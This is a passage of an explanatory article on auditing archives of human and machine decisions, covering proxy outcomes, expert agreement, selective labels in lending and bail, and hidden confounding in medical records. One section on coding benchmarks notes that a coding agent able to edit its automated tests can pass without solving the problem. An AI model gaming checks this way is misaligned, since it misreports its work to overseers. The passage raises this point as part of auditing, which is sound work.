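Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random from each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. The paper describes this as a small correction by doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

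### How a proxy can depart from its target

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts the problems with proxies by how the data came about and identifies five sources of error. It uses Y\* for the outcome decision-makers care about, which nobody observes directly, and Y for the proxy in the records.

| Source of error | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the target | Cost of care understates the needs of people who struggle to get care |
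| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | A patient stays well because of a care programme, and so seems never to have needed it |
| Selective labels | The outcome appears only after one of the possible decisions | A lender sees repayment only on loans it grants |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of case | The archive has few loans to people with short credit histories |
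| Confounding | An unrecorded fact affected both the decision and the outcome | An officer hears on the phone that an applicant is about to lose his job |

Measurement error can occur in any task, even one where the decision doesn't affect the answer, such as estimating the calories in a meal from a photograph. The other four problems arise only where decisions affect outcomes, as they do in most settings an auditor will meet. One archive can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a better definition of default would not provide repayment data for refused applicants.

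Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect a poor proxy, because the held-back data contains the same proxy as the training data. Guerdan and colleagues recommend other checks, including the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier research on child welfare. The auditor imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what could still go wrong. With the hospital algorithm, even a perfect forecast of costs would give low scores to sick people who couldn't get care, so more data or a better model would not solve the problem.

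Another check, *outcome cross-validation*, is to train a model on one proxy and see how well it predicts others. For example, a model trained to predict rearrest should also help predict missed court dates. This check can be too lenient if the auditor looks only at overall results. In the hospital study, every model did reasonably well on every outcome, and the best and worst models differed by at most 4.4 percentage points. But the share of Black patients in the top group varied by 12.6 points. An auditor should repeat the check for each group of people the policy will affect.

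In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor calculates how wrong the proxy would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose one lending policy has a recorded default rate of 9% and another has 10%. If the lender sometimes replaces a failing loan with a new one, the old loan will appear in the records as repaid. The first policy's advantage would disappear if this had happened with 1% of its loans and none of the second's. The auditor can then check a sample of loans recorded as repaid to see whether an error of that size is plausible.

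### Measuring disagreement among decision-makers

St George's hoped its program would remove inconsistencies between selectors. The program may have done so while preserving the prejudice they shared. An auditor needs different tests to find shared bias than to find inconsistency.

Scatter is the easier one to measure, but most archives hold only one decision per case, so the auditor has to collect more. A lender could take 200 old applications, remove the decisions and outcomes, and have the same five officers decide every case independently. A few weeks later, the lender could give each officer 20 of the files again to see how often they disagree with their own earlier decisions.

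The plain agreement rate can flatter the officers, because people who decide at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, a common measure introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two officers each grant 60% of applications, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

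A high kappa does not rule out shared bias, which can be detected only by comparing the group's judgments with something outside the group. Five officers might estimate the default risk of a certain kind of loan at 10%, 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%, when about 12% of such loans have defaulted. Their average estimate is 18%, so their shared bias is 6 percentage points. The estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The average squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation, 6² + 5.7², or about 68. Averaging the five estimates would remove the scatter but leave the bias.

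Where no reliable outcome exists, the auditor can change a single detail of a file and see whether decisions change. For St George's, this would have meant preparing two versions of each application, one with a European surname and one with a non-European surname, and randomly assigning one version to each selector. If the selectors had interviewed 30% of the first set and 20% of the second, the difference would have been due to the surname or to chance. The test can detect such a bias even when selectors agree closely with each other, but only if the auditor thinks to look for it.

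### Learning from experts when they agree

Collecting new decisions from experts is expensive. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to estimate how much experts agree from an archive with only one decision per case. The paper applies the method to a child abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports warrant a visit from a social worker. Existing risk models for this work predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. Removal is a narrow proxy for risk, because a child may be in danger and need help even if removal would be the wrong response.

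In the first of the method's three steps, the developer trains a model to predict the call workers' decisions and selects the cases where it is very confident, for example where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, workers make that decision in about 95% or more of these cases. Low confidence is much weaker evidence that workers disagree, since they may agree for reasons the model can't detect.

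The second step checks that the confidence doesn't come from only one or two workers. If a single worker takes nearly all the night calls, a model may predict her decisions well even though her colleagues would decide differently. This step uses influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more in training. It then drops the cases where a few workers have too much influence on the prediction.

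Finally, the developer trains a new model on the workers' decisions in cases where they seem to agree and on the recorded outcomes in all other cases. Alternatively, the developer can leave the high-agreement cases to the workers and have the model specialise in the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were treating as high-risk some cases that a model predicting removals missed, and that training on the mixed labels significantly improved precision for these cases.

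The method assumes that experts who agree are right, and it fails when they agree because they share a bias. If the selectors at St George's consistently marked down women with good grades, the method would treat those refusals as especially reliable and use them in place of any outcome that might have contradicted them. The influence check wouldn't help, because it detects decisions that depend on a few individuals, and the whole group shared this prejudice.

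The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing the experts' decisions across demographic groups. Neither different nor equal rates would prove whether the decisions were fair, since the groups may differ in actual risk. A developer can't tell from the archive alone whether the experts were right, and so needs other knowledge of the field before using this method.

### Facts and judgements are different labels

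When developers pay people to label examples, the wording of the question matters. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues asked one group of people whether certain facts were true of an item, such as whether a dog in a photograph looked aggressive. They showed another group a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in an apartment building, and asked whether the item violated the rule.

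The people who labelled facts identified features that implied more violations than the other group found. The two sets of answers should match if a rule simply bans anything with a certain feature, but people seem to be more lenient when they know they are judging a breach of a rule. Models trained on the factual labels also predicted more violations.

This can mislead a developer who wants to automate a written rule. For example, a lender might ask clerks to mark every application with a "gap in employment" and then refuse those applicants under a rule against unstable work histories. A clerk who records a gap may not think that six months of parental leave breaks the rule. If a policy will be used to decide whether people break a rule, its training labels should come from people who made that same judgement. The auditor should obtain the exact instructions the labellers received and find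 out whether they knew how the lender would use their answers.

### When a program decides what counts as success

Records of machine decisions often include a success label that another program assigned. For example, when a coding agent changes software, automated tests check whether the change works. Developers can then keep the attempts that pass as training examples, but some of these may be mislabeled if the tests miss errors.

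SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, works this way. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, so a pass could reflect memory as well as skill. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

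The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failure. Even so, 82 problems are about 16% of the full set. This selection also made the audit more likely to catch tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, since a test that accepts wrong answers would tend to make a problem look easy.

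Lenient tests matter more for training, because they let bad examples into the archive. The damage depends on how often the agent succeeds. Consider tests that pass 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones:

| In 1,000 attempts | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 300 | 50 |
| Correct solutions that pass | 270 | 45 |
| Incorrect solutions that pass | 70 | 95 |
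| Share of passes that are wrong | 21% | 68% |

Tests that are tolerable on easier tasks produce mostly bad examples on harder ones. An auditor should therefore draw separate samples of passes and failures at each level of difficulty and have a programmer review them without seeing the test results. This review reveals both incorrect solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. The auditor should also check whether the agent could read or edit the tests, because an agent that can edit them can pass without solving the problem.

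## Accounting for outcomes nobody observed

Automated tests give a result for every attempt a coding agent makes, even if some results are wrong. A lender has no result for many of its decisions, such as the 4,000 refusals in the example file. In this problem, called *selective labels*, the earlier decision determines whether the file contains an outcome. Courts have the same problem, because a judge finds out whether a defendant would skip a hearing only by releasing him.

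### What the granted loans can show

A model trained on the 6,000 loans estimates how often people with given recorded facts default when an officer has approved them. The lender needs to know how often people with the same recorded facts would default if all of them got loans. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, write the first as P(Y | X, D = 1) and the second as P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X is the recorded facts, and D = 1 is the decision that reveals the outcome, which here is approval.

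The default rate among approved applicants can be very different from the rate among all applicants. Suppose 400 applicants have short credit histories. Officers phone each of them, grant loans to the 100 with secure jobs, and don't record what they heard. Five of the 100 default, so the model estimates a 5% risk for anyone with a short credit history. If 90 of the other 300 would have defaulted, the true risk is 95 out of 400, or about 24%. A lender that breaks even at a risk of about 17% would lose money if it relied on the model and approved the whole group. The model can also overestimate risk, for example if officers turned down reliable applicants out of prejudice.

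Even if officers recorded everything they knew, the standard correction for an unrepresentative sample might not work. It gives more weight to the kinds of cases that seldom enter the sample. If officers grant a quarter of the applications of some kind, each loan of that kind counts four times. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that this is rarely a reasonable assumption with selective labels, because the clearest cases for refusal are always refused, so nobody observes their outcomes. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

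### How much the missing outcomes could matter

An auditor can begin without assuming anything about the 4,000 refused applicants. If all of them would have repaid, the only defaults are the 600 in the file, and the default rate among all 10,000 applicants is 6%. If all of them would have defaulted, there are 4,600 defaults and the rate is 46%. The true rate lies between these bounds, which are 40 percentage points apart because the officers refused 40% of the applicants.

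An officer who refuses fewer people leaves a narrower range. Suppose the bank assigns files to officers at random, and one lenient officer decided 1,000 of them. She granted 900 loans, or 90%, and 126 of those borrowers defaulted, or 14%. Only 100 outcomes are missing from her files:

| Files used | Defaults if every refused applicant would have repaid | Defaults if every refused applicant would have defaulted | Range |
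|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 600 | 600 + 4,000 = 4,600 | 6% to 46% |
| The lenient officer's 1,000 | 126 | 126 + 100 = 226 | 12.6% to 22.6% |

Because she received her files at random, her 1,000 applicants should resemble the other 9,000, and her range applies to all 10,000. With a sample of 1,000, each bound has a standard error of about one percentage point.

The narrower range also implies a default rate for the applicants the bank refused. If between 12.6% and 22.6% of all 10,000 applicants would default, that makes 1,260 to 2,260 defaults. The file already contains 600, so the other 660 to 1,660 would have come from the 4,000 refused applicants, a rate of 16.5% to 41.5%. The officers were therefore refusing people who were riskier on average than the ones they approved, 10% of whom defaulted. But at the low end of the range, lending to the average refused applicant would have roughly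 broken even.

### Comparing strict and lenient officers

The auditor can learn more by comparing the lenient officer with her colleagues. For every 1,000 files, the other officers granted about 567 loans and saw 53 defaults, while she granted 900 and saw 126. Her 333 extra loans therefore produced 73 extra defaults, a rate of 22%. This calculation assumes she would have granted every loan her colleagues granted. At a 22% default rate, the lender loses an average of $320 on each extra loan, so she was probably too lenient overall, even if some of those applicants were good risks.

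Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a way to use such differences to test a model, which they called *contraction*. They described it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. To compare a model with a strict officer who granted 600 of 1,000 files, the auditor would:

1. take the 900 loans that the lenient officer granted, none of which the developer used to train the model;
2. rank them by the model's predicted risk;
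3. remove the riskiest 300, which leaves 600, the same number the strict officer granted;
4. count the defaults among those 600 and compare them with the strict officer's.

The auditor doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because all 600 applicants got a loan. If 36 of them defaulted, compared with 60 of the strict officer's borrowers, the model chose better at the same approval rate. It's important to hold that rate fixed because a lender can reduce defaults just by making fewer loans.

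Contraction can't evaluate a policy that would grant 95% of applications, because even the most lenient officer stopped at 90%. It also starts from her approvals, so it tests a combination in which she removes 100 applicants and the model removes 300 more. If the model alone would have approved some of the 100 she rejected, the test doesn't measure how those loans would have turned out. If only one officer is lenient, the result depends on how many files she decided.

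This comparison depends on how the bank assigned files. If it gave the easiest applications to new staff, a new officer could look both lenient and skilful. The auditor should ask how the assignment worked and compare the average credit score, loan amount and income in each officer's files. Clear differences would rule out random assignment, but similar averages wouldn't prove it, because the files could still differ in ways nobody recorded.

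Rule changes can also supply some of the missing outcomes. *Triage Score* (2026), which concerns risk assessment in criminal cases, lists score cutoffs and staggered rollouts among the ways researchers have dealt with selective labels. If the bank lowered its minimum credit score from 640 to 620 in June, loans made after the change show how applicants with scores from 620 to 639 repay. Those loans are a fair guide to the applicants in that range it refused in May only if the economy, the mix of applicants and the officers' incentives stayed about the same.

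### Filling in the missing outcomes

Many developers instead *impute* the missing outcomes, filling them in with estimates. They usually fit a model to the granted loans and apply it to the refused applicants. This assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded facts. Statisticians call outcomes that meet this assumption "missing at random", although the decisions themselves need not be random.

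Suppose a model fitted to the 6,000 loans predicts that 11% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. That adds 440 defaults to the 600 in the file and gives a rate of 10.4% for all applicants. The lender can check this figure only because it has a lenient officer, whose files indicate a rate of 12.6% or more. The gap is about twice the standard error, so the imputed figure is probably too low, and the officers probably refused some applicants for good reasons they didn't record.

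Another approach fills in missing outcomes where experts agree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that filled in a bad outcome for cases that several decision-makers consistently rejected. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova use an early version of the method described above for learning from experts who agree. If the estimated chance of the decision that would reveal a case's outcome is below 5%, they treat the experts' prediction as the outcome. They can then apply the usual weights to the remaining cases, because each had a reasonable chance of an observed outcome.

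They tried this on data from the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report from 2010 to 2014 about each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether a child was living away from home within 730 days, which the data included only if a call worker had referred the case for investigation. On the real data, the added labels did not change the model's overall performance, probably because few of the rejected calls were clear enough to qualify. In a second experiment, the researchers altered the data so that the calls that workers confidently rejected were safe. A model trained only on observed outcomes then did badly on those calls, and testing it only on observed outcomes did not reveal the problem.

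The second test shows how large the hidden error can be, but not whether experts are right, because the researchers built the answer to that question into the data. In later simulations with selective labels, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their method of combining labels outperformed the alternatives except where its main assumption failed.

For the lender, this remedy can also overstate risk. Officers who think like the lender will refuse anyone with a risk above 17%, so they may all refuse an applicant whose risk they put at only 20% or 30%. Recording that applicant as a default would treat the risk as 100%. Expert agreement works better in cases where the answer is nearly certain, such as a call about a child who turns out to live in another state.

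### The New York bail study

The best-known application of these ideas is a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, first circulated in 2017. They used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about three quarters of them before trial. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. The model used criminal records, current charges and age, but not race. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court.

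The researchers then simulated a policy that jailed defendants in order of predicted risk. If it jailed as many people as the judges had, it could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7%. If it instead kept the rate of failures to appear unchanged, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. Judges had released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

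To get the first gain, the policy has to jail some high-risk defendants whom judges released and release some low-risk defendants whom judges jailed. The data show what the first group did after release, but nobody knows what the second group would have done. The researchers imputed the second group's outcomes from released defendants with similar records.

One objection is that judges know things the file omits. If a judge jailed a man with a short criminal record because he was threatening or confused in court, similar men whom judges released are a poor guide to how he would have behaved. The researchers addressed this in several ways, including repeating the calculation on the assumption that jailed defendants were riskier than they looked on paper. They also used contraction, a method that needs no imputed outcomes. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and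 simulated jailing more of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk. In the simulation, this prevented more failures to appear than stricter judges had prevented by jailing the same number.

They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. Following its predictions gave better results than the judges did. The model's data did not include a defendant's manner or the judge's mood, so the influences missing from the data seem to have made the judges' decisions worse on average. Some judges may still have used such information well.

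A second objection is that judges may have had aims other than preventing missed hearings. They may have worried more about violence, or about jailing too many people from one racial group. The researchers replied that their policy could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection only for aims the researchers could measure. A judge may have had a good reason to release a woman despite a higher risk, such as keeping her children out of care, but the simulation would count her release as a mistake if she missed her hearing.

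The contraction result is stronger evidence than the headline figures because it depends on how courts assigned cases, not on imputed outcomes. But it covers only whom to jail next, starting from the most lenient judges. Both results are also simulations, since no judge in the study had used the model, and New York has since overhauled its bail law, in 2020.

### What later research changed

Later researchers have tried to put these comparisons on a firmer basis. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a "heuristic" and treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an *instrument*, something that affects the outcome only through the decision. The calculation of the 22% default rate on the lenient officer's extra loans uses the same idea. The paper also uses differences between decision-makers to train a model, whereas contraction only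 tests one. Ben-Michael and colleagues have also refined the evaluation methods and applied them to a real criminal justice setting (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

Another response to the objection about unseen facts is to collect them. *Triage Score* includes the sworn statements that judges read about each arrest and uses text analysis to adjust for their contents. It argues that its data include all the information the judges had. If so, researchers can compare jailed and released defendants without worrying about a hidden confounder. The same approach would be less convincing in a study of loan officers who rely on unrecorded phone calls.

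Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues (2025) allow for unrecorded reasons but limit how much they could matter. They calculate bounds on a model's performance under different assumptions about how decision-makers selected cases. For the lender, an auditor might assume that refused applicants would have defaulted at a rate between 10%, the rate for approved borrowers, and 30%. The rate for all applicants would then be between 10% and 18%, instead of between 6% and 46%. The auditor has to defend the 30% limit, but a reader who thinks it is too low can try a higher one and see whether the conclusion changes.

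Missing outcomes also make it harder to tell whether a policy is fair. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) studies models that perform about equally well overall but differ in how they treat groups. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) considers all possible algorithms that use the same facts about each case, and measures each algorithm's error for each of two groups and how unequally it treats them. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. The frontier matters in US employment law because an employer may have to give up a selection procedure if another would serve its purpose with less discriminatory impact.

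Selective labels make the results of an algorithm and its rivals uncertain, but the same missing outcomes affect all of them, which can make them easier to compare. Suppose two lending policies would each approve 5,000 past borrowers and the same 300 applicants who were refused loans. Of the past borrowers each policy would approve, 500 defaulted under the first and 400 under the second. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 might have defaulted, so the first policy would have 500 to 800 defaults in total and the second 400 to 700. These ranges overlap, but the second policy has 100 fewer defaults however many of the 300 would have defaulted.

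Liu, Molinari and Velez use this kind of reasoning when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how equally often each group receives a given decision. They test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. An auditor could then recommend replacing a policy without knowing its true error rate. If outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case had a real chance of an observed outcome, they can estimate the frontier itself instead of a range. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they are still developing the software and the applications to real data.

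### Granting some loans at random

A lender that can still collect data can address the problem more directly by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and seeing how many repay. Suppose it would refuse 4,000 people a year and uses software to pick 200 of them at random for loans. If 50 default, the estimated default rate for the whole refused group is 25%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Adding those 1,000 expected defaults to the 600 among approved borrowers gives a default rate of 16% for all applicants, with a likely range of about 13.6% to 18.4%.

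This range is about half as wide as the one from the lenient officer's files, and it doesn't depend on how the bank assigned those files. But at a 25% default rate, the lender loses an average of $500 per loan, or $100,000 in total. In return, it may find people it should have been lending to. Suppose 80 of the 200 had short credit histories but steady rent payments, and eight defaulted. At that 10% default rate, a loan earns $400 on average. The 80 represent about 1,600 of the people refused each year, so lending to all of them would earn about $640,000. If the lender noticed this group only after seeing the results, it should check the finding on a new random sample, because some small group will usually look good by chance.

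IBM Research (2021) treats this as a trade-off between the cost of learning and future gains. In its formula, an accepted case earns 1 − c if it succeeds and −c if it fails, a rejected case earns nothing, and later results count for less. Accepting a case therefore has a positive expected immediate return only if its chance of success is above c, which for this lender is 5/6. A policy that also counts future returns may accept somewhat riskier applicants early on, while the lender can still use what it learns from them. A lender that retrains its model only on applicants it accepted may never discover which of its refusals were mistakes.

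The lender should log the 1-in-20 propensity with each random approval, so that an analyst can count that loan as 20 refused applicants. It should also stop officers from overriding the draw, since vetoing the worst-looking cases would bring back the original problem. These loans can also hurt borrowers, because a default may damage their credit for years. A lender may reasonably exclude applicants who clearly can't afford the payments, but it will then learn nothing about how that group would have repaid. For a judge, a random release could lead to a violent crime, so courts have much more reason to rely on existing differences between judges.

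## Testing for reasons the record leaves out

Most archives hold only some of the reasons behind a decision. Loans approved by lottery are an exception, because the lender knows exactly why those applicants got a loan. But a doctor may treat a man sooner because his skin looks grey, and grey skin may also mean that he is more likely to die. If nobody records that his skin was grey, that fact is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recording every relevant fact can be expensive or even impossible. An auditor should therefore expect hidden confounders in most archives of human decisions, and ask how much damage they could do.

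### How an unrecorded fact can reverse a result

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of an illness and half with a severe form. Doctors can tell which form a patient has, but the records don't include it. The doctors treat 100 of the mild cases and 400 of the severe ones.

| | Mild | Severe | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Deaths among the treated | 4 (4%) | 160 (40%) | 164 (32.8%) |
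| Untreated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Deaths among the untreated | 20 (5%) | 50 (50%) | 70 (14%) |

The treatment cuts the risk of death by a fifth in both groups, but the file contains only the last column, in which the treatment appears to more than double the risk. If doctors had treated everyone, 22% of the patients would have died (20 mild and 200 severe). If they had treated no one, 27.5% would have died (25 mild and 250 severe).

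A program that learned from this file would recommend treating no one and forecast a death rate of 14%. The actual rate would be 27.5%, worse than the 23.4% the doctors achieved. This is one way a policy of giving no drugs can look good on hospital records.

More records of the same kind would not help, because a million patients would give the same two misleading percentages with smaller margins of error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) separates two easily confused claims: that the data support a precise estimate if the analyst's assumptions are true, and that those assumptions are strong enough to determine what a new policy would achieve.

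Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy that had opposite results. The Women's Health Initiative ran the two in parallel. In the observational study, women who took hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among women on hormones that the researchers stopped that arm early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

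Hidden confounding can also make a treatment or rule look better than it is. US hospitals report how often they complete SEP-1, a set of early steps in sepsis care. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study of Medicare patients matched on their estimated propensities. Patients whose care followed SEP-1 were less likely to die within 30 days. But staff may fail to complete the steps because a case is difficult, for example when sepsis begins in hospital or has unusual symptoms. If so, some of the apparent benefit comes from comparing easier cases with harder ones.

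### Checking the balance of the recorded facts

Statisticians often check such comparisons by measuring *covariate balance*, which is how similar the treated and untreated groups are in their recorded facts. For a single decision, the auditor:

1. estimates each patient's propensity from the recorded facts;
2. weights each patient by 1 divided by the propensity of the treatment that patient received;
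3. takes the difference between the weighted averages of the two groups, for each fact, and divides it by a typical standard deviation.

Researchers commonly accept a result below 0.25, and some use a stricter limit of 0.10.

Suppose the hospital's file records whether each patient is 65 or older. Of the 500 severe patients, 350 are in that age group, compared with 150 of the 500 mild ones. Doctors still decide whom to treat by severity alone, and age has no effect of its own on survival. They treat 310 of the 500 older patients (280 severe and 30 mild) and 190 of the 500 younger ones (120 severe and 70 mild). The propensity of treatment is therefore 0.62 for older patients and 0.38 for younger ones, so a treated older patient counts as about 1.6 people and a treated younger patient as about 2.6.

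| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or older, before weighting | 62% | 38% |
| Aged 65 or older, after weighting | 50% | 50% |
| Severe, before weighting (not in the file) | 80% | 20% |
| Severe, after weighting (not in the file) | 77% | 23% |
| Died, before weighting | 32.8% | 14.0% |
| Died, after weighting | 31.6% | 15.5% |

Weighting reduces the standardised difference in age from 0.49 to zero, so the file passes the check, but the treatment still appears to double the risk of death.

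This is because doctors treated 310 of the 500 older patients, and weighting each of the 310 by 500/310 makes them count as 500 older patients, whatever reason the doctors had for choosing them. In symbols, let X be the recorded facts, let A be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, and let e(X) be the true probability of treatment given X. The average of AX/e(X) over all patients equals the average of X, whether or not some unrecorded fact also influenced the doctors.

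A failed check is still useful, since it can reveal a badly fitted propensity model or too few comparable patients.

### Balance over a sequence of decisions

For a trajectory, the auditor repeats the check at every step, comparing patients who have had the same treatment so far and now receive different ones. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the product of the propensities of all decisions up to that point. These weights grow quickly. A patient whose first six treatments each had a propensity of 0.3 counts as about 1,370 people, so a few unusual patients can dominate an average. Comparable patients also become scarce, because 25 possible treatments at each step produce 15,625 possible sequences after three steps.

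Some measures of balance work better than others. In *Evaluation and comparison of covariate balance metrics in studies with time-dependent confounding* (2024), Adenyo, Guertin and colleagues adapted several measures to treatments that change over time, then used a simulation to test how closely each one tracked the bias in the estimated effect. Mahalanobis balance, which combines all the recorded facts into one score and allows for correlations between them, tracked it best.

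### A test on sepsis records

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied a balance check to sepsis treatment in intensive care, a standard problem in offline reinforcement learning. They used the same data, in the same form, as many earlier studies. Doctors choose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which makes 25 possible actions. The records cover the 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and the 48 hours after it in four-hour blocks, so a trajectory has up to 18 steps.

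The earlier studies of this kind had no propensity models, so the researchers built their own. The median imbalance across the recorded facts stayed above 0.25. Weighting improved on the unweighted data only for the first three steps among the patients used to fit the model, and the first two among held-back patients. When they reduced the choice to five levels of fluid, weighting helped for the first four steps among held-back patients.

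The researchers then tried two common ways to control very large weights, but both hid the damage those weights did and made the balance look better than it was. *Clipping* caps the weights. If the cap is 1,000 and every recorded action had a propensity of 0.3, every patient's weight reaches the cap by the sixth step. From then on all patients have equal weights, so the check gives the same result as no weighting. The *Hájek estimator* divides by the total weight of the patients who had the same treatments. If only one such patient is left, that patient's weight cancels out, however large it is.

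Spear and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their findings. Existing studies may be at high risk of bias, from hidden confounding or a badly fitted propensity model. Or current balance measures may not work for long trajectories because their variance is too high. In either case, they argue, nobody can conclude that these studies are statistically robust.

Some of their evidence supports the second reading. Using fewer actions, which left more patients per action, improved the balance. When the researchers cut the training data to the size of the held-back set, weighting helped for no more steps than it had in that set. However, the fluid-only propensity model also predicted the doctors' choices better, so the better balance may not have come from sample size alone.

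The 0.25 threshold is also hard to apply here because the researchers divided each difference by its standard error instead of the usual standard deviation, which is much larger. They acknowledge that the threshold isn't rigorous for their version. In a large sample with perfect balance, such a score would exceed 0.25 about 80% of the time by chance, so the comparison with unweighted data is better evidence of trouble than the threshold.

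Some of the imbalance after the first step may also be an effect of treatment, an explanation the paper doesn't consider. Its formula compares patients whose whole course of treatment has differed, including earlier steps. By the fourth step, a patient who has had high doses of vasopressors should have different blood pressure from one who has had none, because vasopressors raise blood pressure. Even perfect weights would not remove that difference.

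### Why the check can't find a hidden confounder

The paper also describes the balance check as "a test for hidden confounding". The hospital example contradicts this, since a correct propensity model balanced age perfectly but left severity unbalanced at 77% and 23%. The paper's argument applies the check to all the facts, including the missing one. That would expose the problem, but nobody can calculate the balance of a fact that isn't in the file. Later in the paper, Spear and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the claim.

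Over a sequence of decisions, a hidden reason can sometimes create a detectable pattern in the recorded data. If doctors keep responding to an unrecorded sign of severity, their earlier choices help predict their later ones. A propensity model that uses only the latest readings will then be wrong, and the check may fail. But it would fail in the same way if doctors followed a protocol that depended on yesterday's dose, so the failure doesn't identify the cause.

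Good balance can mislead even when no necessary information is missing. The preprint *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which four quantities determined both treatment and outcome. An analyst could see only distorted versions of the four, though these contained enough information to estimate the effect correctly. With 1,200 simulated patients, balance on the original quantities closely tracked the error in the estimated effect, but balance on the distorted versions tracked it poorly. A simple regression model appeared well balanced on the distorted versions but was badly balanced on the originals, and its estimate had a large error.

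This can happen because most checks compare averages. If one group is all 50-year-olds and the other is half 20-year-olds and half 80-year-olds, their average ages are identical. An auditor can catch that case by comparing the spread of each fact as well as its average, and by looking at combinations of facts.

Analysts can also produce good balance by design. *Improving Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) adjusts weights until the recorded facts match. In data from a study with repeated visits, this gave almost exact balance whichever model supplied the initial weights. Such methods can improve an estimate, but an auditor shouldn't count this balance as independent evidence that the propensity model is right.

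### Asking what the decision-makers knew

Testing for hidden confounding requires information or assumptions from outside the data. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) explains that records of ordinary decisions can't show whether treated and untreated people would otherwise have fared alike, and proposes comparing the records with a randomised trial. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) claims to detect hidden confounders in a single dataset, and reports good results on simulated data and a dataset of twins. It notes that existing methods rely on assumptions about the structure of the data. Auditors should find out what any detection method they use assumes, because a finding of no confounding is only reliable if those assumptions hold.

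The people who made the decisions are often the easiest source of outside information. The auditor can pick pairs of patients whose records look almost identical but who received different treatments, and ask the doctors what made the difference. It's better to ask within days, before the doctors forget, and without telling them how the patients fared. If several doctors mention grey skin or confusion, the auditor can look for those signs in written notes or have staff record them from then on.

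A small sample can expose a large problem. If reviewers graded severity from the notes of 100 treated and 100 untreated patients in the hospital example, they would find about 80 severe cases in the first group and 20 in the second. The auditor could then estimate death rates separately for mild and severe patients, and would find that the treatment helps, although it had appeared harmful. But people don't always know why they made a decision, and some will give the reason that sounds best. The doctors may also have left, or the notes may be too sparse to grade.

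### Outcomes the decision could not have changed

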